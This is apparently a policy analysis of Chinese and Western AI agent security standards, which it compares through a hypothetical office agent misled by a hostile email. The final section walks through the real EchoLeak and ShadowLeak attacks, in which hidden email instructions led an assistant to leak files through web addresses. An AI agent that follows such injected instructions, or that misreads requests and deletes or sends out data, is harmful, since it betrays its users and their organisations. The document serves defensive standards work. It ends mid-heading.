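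### TC260 and the internet regulator

TC260 is formally a committee of the Standardization Administration of China, but it has close ties to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. Its chair is Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, according to the agenda of its March 2026 meetings from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. Companies have good reason to take even voluntary TC260 documents seriously, because their regulator probably helped shape them. TC260 also has foreign links. Li Tieyan of Huawei, who spoke at the same meetings, is a vice chair of the AI security committee at ETSI, the European standards body.

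TC260's documents often start as voluntary guidance and later become national standards. In 2023 it issued a practice guide on labelling AI-generated content, and by 2025 there was a mandatory standard on the subject, GB 45438. The rules for generative AI services began as a technical document in February 2024 and became a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654, in April 2025.

The framework helps set the agenda for this work. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement version 1.0 four months after releasing it. They compare the framework to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and other regulation much faster.

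Outsiders cannot always follow the process. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the full text of new standards often appears months late. GB/T 45654, for example, appeared on TC260's website two months after it was officially issued.

### Three classes of risk

Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks in three classes. The examples in the second column come from Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy.

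| Class | Examples | At the furniture company |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risks, from the technology itself | Decisions that nobody can explain, biased training data, vulnerability to adversarial attacks, leaks of personal data | The downloaded model contains a backdoor |
| Application risks, from using the technology | Flaws in chips or software, deepfakes, failures in critical infrastructure, help with making weapons | A swindler uses AI to imitate a supplier's voice on the telephone |
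| Derivative risks, from the wider effects of AI | Lost jobs, heavy use of electricity, students who stop thinking for themselves, AI that escapes human control | The company stops hiring purchasing assistants |

Sources disagree on whether the third class was new in version 2.0. Geopolitechs describes all three as part of version 1.0, while SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* counts only two in that version and presents derivative risks as the main addition in 2.0. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, gives the same account as SESEC. Version 1.0 mentioned some social effects, including changes in attitudes to employment, so part of the disagreement may be about headings rather than content.

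TC260's framework classifies risks by where they come from, whereas NIST's taxonomy starts from an attacker. This makes TC260's framework broader but less exact. For example, the Lindqvist email works because of a weakness in the model, which is an inherent risk, but does its damage through the way the company uses the agent, which is an application risk. An analyst could justify putting it in either class.

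Version 2.0 also pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures, so readers can see where a countermeasure is weak or missing. Sheehan and Singer found that the one for open-source models is weak. According to the framework, a defect in a freely downloadable model can spread to everything built on it, which is how the furniture company could acquire its backdoor. The only proposed countermeasure is to strengthen assessment of how such defects spread.

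The countermeasure for weapons also has a gap. The framework warns that terrorists could use an AI system's ability to look up documents to obtain dangerous knowledge. It recommends keeping sensitive material out of training data, but this would not stop a model from finding the same material on the web.

SESEC also reports that version 2.0 arranges its advice by stage of an AI system's life, whereas version 1.0 gave separate advice to each group, such as developers and users. ETSI uses a similar arrangement by stage.

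### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". TC260 uses "safety" in the English title of its framework and "security" in its English title for GB/T 45654, although both Chinese titles use *anquan*. CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" for GB/T 45654 because they judged that it deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. That choice is debatable, since part of the standard concerns users who deliberately try to obtain illegal content.

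English-speaking drafters tend to treat safety and security as separate fields. Security usually involves an adversary, so NIST had to define a new kind of incident for an agent that causes harm without an adversary. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a framework for it can put a hostile email, a wrong medical answer and an agent that deletes the inbox under one heading, whether or not anyone attacked the system.

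The word allows a broad scheme but does not require one. German *Sicherheit* has the same double meaning, but German engineers still write standards that deal only with attacks. TC260 also defines some terms narrowly. Version 2.0 defines data poisoning as an attacker using tampered, false or misleading data to "pollute" a model's probability distribution, the pattern of likely outputs it has learned. A false address in the office agent's memory doesn't change the model, so it probably isn't data poisoning under this definition, although it is under CEN and CENELEC's draft.

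### Five levels of risk

Version 2.0 introduced a five-level scale: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. An organisation places an AI application on the scale by considering its purpose, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. The furniture company's agent would probably score low for how widely it is used, because only one office uses it, and higher for intelligence, because it plans its own steps.

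These factors leave out an agent's permissions, which matter a great deal. An agent that can read the price list and one that can open the whole shared drive may have the same purpose, model and single user. An assessor could consider permissions under the application's purpose, but two assessors might do so differently. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system, scores tools and autonomy separately.

TC260 left the details to a national standard and to each industry's regulators. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft the standard, which had reached the draft-for-comment stage by March 2026, according to SESEC.

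### Agents and loss of control

Version 2.0 defines an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive its surroundings, make decisions and act to achieve a goal, generally with memory, planning and tool use. NIST and ETSI use similar definitions.

The framework deals with loss of control most directly in an appendix on trustworthy AI. Its first principle is that humans should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers, which cut a system off automatically, and one-click controls for the operator. Even as a suggestion, this goes further than ETSI's standard, which does not explicitly require a way to stop an agent. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0.

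The framework uses "loss of control" in more than one sense. In its warning about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the term also means that dangerous knowledge gets into the wrong hands, even if the AI system does exactly what its user asks. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security studies centre in Beijing, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a system that stops following rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. If the office agent deletes unanswered mail, control is lost only in the first of these senses, because the company can still switch the agent off.

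TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, lists a CAC technical centre among the organisations that helped write it under the regulator's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes and the grading principles. Its English contents page calls the third class both "secondary" and "derivative", and a crosswalk should treat the two terms as the same class.

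The biggest change in version 3.0 is an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It takes up about nine pages in Chinese, while the whole list of application risks takes up about six. In the preface, TC260 says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that dangers in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress could go beyond human control. The new version keeps the governing principle on preventing loss of control that TC260 added in version 2.0.

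华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with Wen Yuheng on an overseas Chinese news site, also notes that version 3.0 lists the risks of agents and of robots separately. Wen says that the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies.

### Testing what a model produces

In GB/T 45654, TC260 turns a broad idea of security into something an assessor can measure. China's market regulator and the Standardization Administration issued the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Although the standard is voluntary, it supports the registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so their providers have a strong reason to comply.

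Most of the standard concerns content security, the category under which Chinese regulators treat prohibited or harmful output as a security matter. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender or age |
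| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing another company's trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to someone's health |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Badly inaccurate or useless answers in areas such as medicine and finance |

The provider checks its training data first. If more than 5% of a sample from a source is illegal or harmful, the provider may not use that source. The provider then filters the collected data and builds banks of test questions, including one with at least 2,000 questions on the 31 risks. That bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others, and the provider must update it every month.

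| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
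| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The main text requires the 90% threshold, but the thresholds for refusals and filtered training data appear only in an appendix of reference methods.

The last test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. A model that refused most of these questions would fail, but one that refused only those on Chinese history might still pass, because they can make up as little as 4% of the question bank.

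These pass marks apply to all risks combined, with no separate mark for any single risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on promoting terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. The model might also pass the refusal test. If that test's bank of 500 had 20 such questions, a model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of about 96%.

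The standard also covers attacks, but far less precisely. Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and monitor inputs to prevent injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. For inputs, the assessor checks that the provider has a monitoring system, a detection method and logs. The standard includes no test bank of hostile emails and sets no maximum rate of successful injections, so a model that obeyed half of all hidden instructions could comply if the provider had all three.

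This limits the standard's usefulness for agents. The office agent is outside its scope because only the company's staff use it. If a provider offered a similar agent to the public, the tests would examine what the agent wrote. After the Lindqvist email, it might send the tender files to a stranger while writing a polite and accurate summary of the morning's mail. The tests wouldn't detect the leak, because the summary would contain none of the 31 risks.

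CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### The January 2026 draft guide

In January 2026 TC260 released a draft practice guide for comment, aimed at organisations in any industry that use AI. The guide, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (roughly "Guidelines for the secure use of AI: general rules", 2026), was meant to head a series that would include guides for particular industries. Two large state banks and several public agencies for health, education and transport helped write it.

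The draft combines TC260's other documents into a procedure. An organisation identifies its risks using the three classes of Framework 2.0 and rates the application on the five-level scale. It then assesses how well each company involved can manage AI securely, and each company's level must be at least as high as the application's. If the furniture company's agent were rated level three and its supplier only level two, the supplier would have to improve or the company would have to replace it. ETSI also requires checks on suppliers, but doesn't link them to a score for the application.

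The rest of the guidance covers seven stages, from planning to retirement. During planning, the organisation names the person mainly responsible for security and prepares ways to take over the system, restore an earlier version or shut it down in an emergency. It tests the system before deployment and at least once a year afterwards. The draft also encourages organisations to arrange unconditional help in advance for victims of serious accidents, because it can be hard to establish who is to blame when nobody can explain what a model did.

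TC260 links content closely with attacks. In a single sentence on deployment, it advises organisations to block illegal content and prompt injection, and to keep output within the system's business purpose.

The draft's glossary copies Framework 2.0's definition of an agent, but its guidance for the seven stages never mentions agents. For systems on a private cloud or a local server, the draft advises the organisation to strictly control what users and programs can access, which would help protect the tender files. For a public cloud, it recommends encryption, isolation and audit logs but does not mention limits on permissions. China's general rules on system security, which the draft also cites, may supply those limits.

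There was no sign of a final version by early December 2026. The draft relies on two national standards, one for grading applications and one for assessing companies' capabilities, both of which SESEC lists as drafts for comment in March. Framework 3.0 has since replaced the version the draft cites, and TC260 has moved on to guides and standards specifically for agents.

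## China's rules for agents in 2026

By the end of July 2026, TC260 had issued a guide to deploying and using agents, opened two related drafts for comment and taken on a mandatory national standard. Much of this work followed the sudden popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

### OpenClaw and the first warnings

OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and its use grew very rapidly, according to the *Case Study* (2026) by IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator. Its Chinese nickname is "the lobster". A user sends OpenClaw a request through a chat program such as WhatsApp or WeChat. OpenClaw passes the request to a language model and carries out the model's plan on a computer, where it can run commands, open files and control the browser. Add-ons called skills connect it to other programs.

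Chinese companies soon offered easier versions of OpenClaw. The technology news site DoNews lists on its *openclaw* page a version for businesses from Baidu in March 2026 and one from Tencent Cloud in April that customers could set up in ten minutes. Baidu also hosted a forum where only agents could post, which had 40,000 followers by the end of March.

The wide permissions that make OpenClaw useful also make it risky. A Chinese university's security notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, lists five risks:

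- Older versions accepted connections from any network address by default, and outsiders could reach more than 340,000 copies worldwide over the internet.
- Hidden instructions on a web page can make OpenClaw run harmful commands.
- OpenClaw can misunderstand its user and delete or send out emails, business data or passwords.
- Malicious skills can steal keys or install backdoors.
- Strangers who charge a fee to install OpenClaw may install malware with it.

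Official warnings followed quickly. The Chinese AI industry alliance AIIA (中国人工智能产业发展联盟) cites advice from the industry ministry's vulnerability platform on 11 March, its own warning on 12 March and an alert from a national cybersecurity centre on 13 March. Cui (2026) reports in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that the national emergency response centre (CNCERT) and an industry association published guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers on 22 March.

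### The alliance's nine risks

AIIA released a fuller guide at its annual meeting in April, according to GMT8 Press' *"OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide" officially released* (2026). The guide is voluntary and covers OpenClaw, customised versions of it, and other agents with a similar design. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote it with seven companies, including Huawei, Baidu and Tencent Cloud. Baidu and Tencent sell products of this kind, so they had a stake in its recommendations for providers. The checklist still has more items for providers (30) than for users (22).

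AIIA sorts six technical risks by the part of the system where they arise, and adds three management risks. The examples in the last column apply them to the furniture company.

| Where the risk arises | Risk | At the furniture company |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Impersonation and unauthorised access | Someone steals the manager's access token and gives the agent orders |
| Input | Prompt injection, poisoned documents, illegal or harmful output | The Lindqvist email |
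| Control | Excess permissions, hijacked machines | The agent can open the whole shared drive |
| Execution | Departure from the user's intention, failures that spread between agents | The agent misreads a request and sends the tender files to the wrong firm |
| Ecosystem | Vulnerable or tampered components, data leaks | A skill that the IT department installed steals passwords |
| Operations | Gaps in logs and monitoring | Nobody can trace the leak back to the email |
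| Compliance | Breaches of rules on data, security or model registration | The agent sends personal data abroad illegally |
| Maintenance | Poor alarms and emergency plans | Nobody notices strange activity overnight |
| People | Careless use, shared accounts | Two employees share the agent's administrator password |

This arrangement helps a company decide where to put its defences, but it is less useful for counting incidents, because one incident can fall under several categories. The Lindqvist leak, for example, enters through the input, succeeds because of a control fault and goes unexplained because of an operations fault. AIIA evidently expects overlap, since it divides an OpenClaw-type agent into four layers and assigns four to six of the nine risks to each.

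AIIA's input category also includes content security, grouping hidden instructions with prompts that lead the agent to produce illegal material, much as TC260 did in its January draft. However, AIIA warns that the risks of agents extend beyond content to system operations, data flows and business processes.

AIIA uses "loss of control" in a narrow sense. Its glossary defines "cascading loss of control" as a chain of events in which an attacker uses one compromised agent or machine to reach others. An agent that deletes a user's inbox with no attacker involved would instead count as a departure from the user's intention.

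### From installation to removal

AIIA bases much of its advice on least privilege. The provider should limit the networks, business systems, data, interfaces and add-ons that the agent can use. High-risk tools should be off by default and require a person's approval for each use. The customer should then check these settings, expand access only as needed and review the settings every month or quarter.

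Customers should also require a person to confirm before an agent deletes important files, transfers money or releases sensitive data. At the furniture company, the manager could then stop the tender files before they went out. AIIA's basic checklist includes this confirmation, whereas ETSI's standard only recommends building in the means for human oversight.

The guide also deals with memory, which ETSI's standard mostly leaves out. AIIA asks providers to limit what an agent stores long-term, mask sensitive information and delete old notes. The stated purpose is to prevent leaks from past conversations. Deleting old notes would also remove the false "new address for contracts", but the agent might already have sent a contract there by then. The checklist has no item for verifying where a note came from.

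AIIA wants a structured log of users' instructions, conversations, tool calls and system operations, with companies keeping the key logs for at least six months. These records would give an investigator a good chance of finding the hostile email. They would also contain a lot of private correspondence, a disadvantage that ETSI tries to avoid in its guide.

If something goes wrong, a designated security administrator should know how to stop the agent, disable its credentials and isolate the affected machines, and in what order. AIIA is less specific about groups of agents. It asks providers to set security policies that prevent failures from spreading, but does not explain what the policies should contain.

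Under the instructions for removing an agent, the customer lists every key and access token, revokes them, and then tries a revoked key to confirm that it no longer works. The provider ends all the agent's processes, deletes its cloud storage and backups, and gives the customer written steps for cancelling any permissions on other companies' systems that the provider cannot cancel. These steps matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent connected to a dozen services can leave behind a working key for each one.

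### The May policy opinions

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued "implementation opinions" that set policy for AI agents, according to its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). It issued them jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

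*经济热点快评|为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* (2026), a commentary in 人民日报, the Communist Party's main newspaper, describes the opinions as China's first rules specifically for agents. One reason it gives for them is that OpenClaw had shown that instructions could induce an agent to launch cyberattacks. The opinions' definition of an agent is close to the one in TC260's framework.

The opinions are a policy document and do not classify attacks. The three agencies treat security as a minimum condition for the industry's growth, but also want people to use agents more. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) counts 19 priority uses, in fields such as energy, health care, banking and the courts. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* adds that the opinions came just over two weeks after Beijing blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a Chinese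 agent company, and takes this as a sign that the government considers agents strategically sensitive.

The agencies also called for national standards, including standards for connections between agents. Work on some of the documents below began before May, but together they supply much of the technical detail that the opinions do not specify.

| Document | Body in charge | Stage by early December 2026 | Status |
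|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to OpenClaw-type agents | AIIA | Released in April | Voluntary |
| Guide to deploying and using agents | TC260 | Issued on 1 July | Voluntary practice guide |
| Guides to agent interaction and AI browsers | TC260 | Drafts of 29 July | Voluntary, if issued |
| GB/Z 185-2026 on connecting agents | The market regulator and the Standardization Administration | Published in June | Guidance document |
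| Basic security requirements for agent applications | CAC, through TC260 | Planned since 27 June | Mandatory, once in force |
| Security requirements for a tool protocol | The industry ministry | Proposed by October | Industry standard, if approved |

### TC260's guide to deploying and using agents

TC260 sought comments from 31 March to 15 April 2026 on a draft guide whose title referred to "OpenClaw-type" agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), a record of technology regulation. When TC260 issued the guide on 1 July, it had dropped OpenClaw from the title and broadened the guide to cover agents in general.

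Standards documents rarely have a product name in the title, but practice guides are meant to be topical. TC260 describes them as technical documents that its secretariat writes on themes such as laws, standards and current events in cybersecurity. This also helps explain how the guide went from public draft to final version in three months.

The guide covers assessing, deploying, operating and decommissioning an agent, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from an American technology industry office in Beijing. The guide links these stages to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A company that breaches those laws can face legal consequences whether or not the guide is binding.

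The public summaries list these four stages but not the risk categories in TC260's guide or the detailed duties at each stage. AIIA's guide came out ten days after TC260's draft and covers a similar sequence of stages, but its list of risks is not a reliable substitute because TC260 could have sorted the risks differently or changed its categories after the consultation.

The summaries also differ on whom the guide is for. Digital Policy Alert mentions organisations, while USITO includes individuals. This matters for OpenClaw because many people installed it on their own computers, with no IT department to limit its permissions.

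### Agents that talk to each other, and browsers that act

On 29 July TC260 released two more draft practice guides, one on interaction between agents and one on AI browsers, and invited comments until 12 August. USITO's *Call for Comments* (2026) lists their intended readers as providers of AI browsers, agent services and tools, whereas the other July guide is for people and organisations that deploy or use agents.

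The interaction draft covers contact between agents and with outside tools. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) lists its subjects as authentication, access control, secure communication, risk management, registration and discovery, and tool calls. The summary does not explain how each safeguard would work, so the table applies the usual meanings of five of them to the furniture company.

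| Safeguard | What it usually does | Attack that it would hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Checks who sent a message | An attacker's program poses as the office agent and asks the accounting agent to pay an invoice |
| Access control | Limits what a known sender may ask for | The real office agent, which a hostile email has misled, asks for a payment that it has no authority to request |
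| Secure communication | Prevents others from reading or changing messages on the way | An attacker changes the bank account number in a message between the two agents |
| Registration and discovery | Controls which agents others can find and use | An attacker lists a fake delivery agent under a copy of a real one's description |
| Control of tool calls | Checks which tool an agent uses, and with what command | A hostile email makes the agent attach a tender file to a reply |

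Authentication alone would not stop the attack in which the office agent picks up a false bank account from an email and passes it to the accounting agent, because the message does come from the office agent and nobody has changed it on the way. Access control would help if the accounting agent accepted new bank details only from a person. Otherwise, the accounting agent would also have to check the content of the message.

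According to MLex, the draft is meant to address identity spoofing, unauthorised access and cascading hallucinations. "Cascading hallucinations" closely matches an entry in OWASP's longer threat list, where false statements spread from one step or agent to the next. Its inclusion in the draft suggests that TC260 is concerned about both impostors and genuine agents that pass on bad information.

The model in an AI browser reads web pages and can act on them, for example by filling in a form. Anyone who can publish a page can try to inject instructions into the browser, which may already have the user's logins for mail and banking. Public summaries of TC260's browser draft do not describe its requirements.

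Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026) records that the consultation on the interaction guide ended on 12 August. By early December there was no sign of a final version of either guide.

### The planned mandatory standard

On 27 June 2026, the Standardization Administration of China ordered work on 29 mandatory national standards (国家标准委, 2026). Most cover machinery, but the first is for agents. Its Chinese title means "Basic security requirements for agent applications", and its plan number is 20263116-Q-252.

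The CAC is in charge of the standard, and TC260 is the responsible committee. The drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT. They have 18 months, the longest period on the list, which would take them to late December 2027. China Mobile staff also proposed a security test for agents in *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

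The Standardization Administration also ordered an English edition from the same three organisations, the only translation in the plan. Foreign companies that want to offer agents in China will then have an official English text, although the order does not commit any other country to accept the standard. The order also settles the translation of *anquan*, which is "security" in the English title.

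The standard will apply to agent products and services for the public, according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), an article that Xinhua republished from the telecoms newspaper 人民邮电报. It would therefore probably not cover the furniture company's internal agent, which is also outside the scope of the rules for generative AI services, but it would cover an agent that anyone can sign up for. It is less clear whether it would cover OpenClaw itself, which people can download and run without buying a service.

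The newspaper names four threats that make the standard necessary. All four could describe the Lindqvist leak.

| Threat | In the Lindqvist leak |
|---|---|
| Information leakage | An outsider receives the tender files |
| Loss of control over permissions | The agent can open files that its job does not require |
| Tool abuse | The agent sends the files with its ordinary mail program |
| Intent deviation | The agent stops doing what the manager asked |

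The article gives these four as reasons for writing a standard, and the drafters may choose other categories. None is a method of attack, such as prompt injection or data poisoning, and most can happen without an attacker. A standard built around them could cover an agent that misreads an honest request, a case that NIST's taxonomy and CEN-CENELEC's draft both leave out.

None of the four is about prohibited content either. The newspaper explains that the risks have spread from what AI systems output to what they do on their own. TC260's existing tests for generative AI services cover a model's answers, so testing an agent's actions would be a substantial change.

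According to the article, there will also be testable requirements, which would serve as a legal basis for supervision, market access and technical evaluation. A pass mark for "intent deviation" will be harder to set than one for a chatbot's answers, because the assessor first has to establish what the user intended.

There was no sign of a draft text by early December 2026.

### Identity codes and tracing

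While TC260 works on security, other bodies have published standards for connecting agents. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026), an article in China's official science newspaper, 科技日报, reported on 9 June that regulators had approved the GB/Z 185-2026 series. The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the work, with more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University.

科技日报 counts eight documents, while *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (赵, 2026) counts seven. Both list the same seven subjects: overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool calls.

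Two protocols already serve similar purposes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers find each other and exchange work. Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026) reports that the industry ministry believes neither has produced an international consensus or fully meets the industry's needs.

The series is also a security measure. 21世纪经济报道's *工信部：推进AI隐私保护等标准研制* (2026) lists identity spoofing and data leaks among the dangers the series addresses. Yicai names identity codes, accounts, credentials and authentication as the series' mechanisms for trusted identity, and 赵 adds tracing of the whole process. Neither article defines these terms, so the table uses their ordinary meanings in computer security.

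| Mechanism | Likely purpose | Effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Identity code | Gives each agent its own identifier | Prevents confusion between the real accounting agent and another with the same name |
| Identity account | Holds the agent's registered details | Makes it harder to use an agent that nobody answers for |
| Credential | Proves that an agent is entitled to its code | Stops an attacker who has copied the code but lacks the proof |
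| Authentication | Checks the proof before agents work together | Keeps a fake supplier's agent from collecting confidential prices |
| Tracing | Records which agent did what | Does not stop an attack, but can show where a false instruction came from |

Identity codes would do little against the Lindqvist email, because the office agent's identity stays valid after it reads the email. If the agent then passed a false bank account to the accounting agent, investigators could trace the payment back to the office agent. To trace it further, to the email, they would also need a record of what the office agent had read.

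The series is still at an early stage of use, so it is not yet clear how many attacks its identity codes will prevent. Xinhua reported in July that the committee behind it had handed out the first "identity code nodes" and planned further standards on auditing agents and on transactions between them. In November, Ao Li, a vice president of CAICT, said connections between different organisations' agents were still in technical trials, according to 科技日报's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026).

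The same article covers a voluntary pact that CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and 16 other organisations launched in November. The members promise to work on registering agents, monitoring them while they run and cutting them off when they behave abnormally. They also promise to try to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources, a response to the malicious add-ons that affected OpenClaw's users. Identity codes alone would not solve that problem, because a properly registered agent can still install a malicious skill.

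### Tool protocols and filing

The industry ministry is also working on standards for the connections between agents and tools. According to 雷达财经's *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026), a short financial news report, the ministry sought comments on proposed industry standards, including security requirements for applications of MCP and a classification of agents' interfaces with basic requirements for each type.

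A standard for MCP could address excessive access, which identity checks miss. When the office agent opens a file through MCP, the file server may identify the agent correctly and still give it more access than it should have. Security requirements could limit what each connection allows and require a record of every call. The proposal is still at an early stage, so it is unclear whether the ministry will choose those measures or how it will divide the work with TC260, whose interaction draft also covers tool calls.

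China may also extend its filing system to agents. Zhao Jingwu (2026) reports in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* that the new five-year plan for digital development calls for better assessment and filing of agents, AI models that run on users' devices, and services that imitate human companions. Zhao argues that agents have upset the balance between attack and defence, because an agent can search for weaknesses and write phishing emails continuously, while defenders still rely on people.

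Filing could give the security standards more force, as registration already does for TC260's voluntary rules on generative AI services. If the CAC used the mandatory standard in the same way, a company might have to show that its agent met the requirements before offering it to the public.

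## The same attack classified under each scheme

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal a company's files by sending one email to an employee. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its user's mail and documents. EchoLeak resembles the Lindqvist attack, but it was found in a real product and several people have since classified it, so it is a good test of how far the schemes agree.

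### How EchoLeak worked

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe a chain that comes down to four links:

1. The attacker sends an email that looks like ordinary business. It contains instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader, and this gets it past Microsoft's filter.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot looks up material for its answer and puts the email into the same prompt as internal files.
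3. Copilot follows the instructions. It copies sensitive details from the files into a web address in its answer, and doesn't mention the email.
4. The program that displays the answer contacts that address automatically, through a Microsoft service that the security rules allow. The details reach the attacker's server.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both described it as needing no privileges or user action.

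EchoLeak stood out mainly because the employee did not have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, but that claim is too broad. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

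### Each link under each scheme

The table lists each link under the nearest category or clause. The NIST column uses the final 2025 edition of the taxonomy, and the OWASP column uses both the agentic list and the 2026 LLM list.

| Link | NIST taxonomy | OWASP | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | TC260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile email arrives | Indirect prompt injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack; Prompt Injection | 5.1.2-2, on withstanding attacks | 10.6, on generative AI | Inherent risk (adversarial attack) |
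| Email and files share a prompt | None | Excessive Agency, arguably | 5.1.2-6, on permissions | 10.5, on model flaws | Inherent risk (weakness in the model) |
| File contents go into the answer | Compromising connected resources | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 5.1.2-2 again | 10.4, on confidentiality attacks, arguably | "Information leakage", a stated reason for the planned mandatory standard |
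| Display program sends them out | None | Improper Output Handling | Principle 6, on infrastructure, at most | Outside the scope | Application risk (software flaw) |

An analyst who used only OWASP's agentic list would probably record one threat, as Sotiropoulos and colleagues did when they gave EchoLeak as their example of Agent Goal Hijack. With OWASP's LLM list, the analyst could record four threats. Improper Output Handling fits especially well, because the 2026 edition extended it to programs that automatically fetch a link from a model's answer. Reddy and Gujral used the 2023 edition and classified the attack under five entries, including one on people's overreliance on AI.

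Small changes to the attack scenario also change its classification. In his slides, Sotiropoulos describes a variant in which the agent emails earlier messages and attachments to the attacker. That variant would also count as Tool Misuse. The real Copilot could not send email on its own.

Using NIST's taxonomy, the analyst would record one attack with two labels, one for the attacker's route and one for what the attacker gained. The taxonomy has no entry for the last step of the attack, which is an ordinary web security problem, and CEN and CENELEC also leave it to conventional cybersecurity. Yet blocking that step would have prevented the theft even after Copilot had followed the email's instructions.

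The provisions of EN 304 223 don't name indirect prompt injection, but the duties to withstand attacks and limit permissions would still apply.

The second link is the hardest to classify. Reddy and Gujral treat it as a breach of least privilege because Copilot mixed an outsider's email with internal files, but Sotiropoulos notes that Copilot used the victim's own permissions. Whether that was too much access depends on whether an assistant needs to open everything its user can.

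The vulnerability database GCVE shows that Microsoft classified EchoLeak under a single heading, CWE-74 ("Injection" for short), from CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. That heading covers many older flaws, including SQL injection, so readers learn little from it about what was new in EchoLeak.

Attacks with similar labels can also differ in ways that matter to the defender. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool similar to EchoLeak, let an attacker use hidden text in an email to make the tool collect data from the user's inbox and send it to the attacker's web page. It would get much the same labels as EchoLeak, plus Tool Misuse because the tool opened the page itself. However, the outgoing request came from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the victim's company might therefore find no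 trace of it on its own machines, and none of the labels would indicate this.

### Six threats in every scheme

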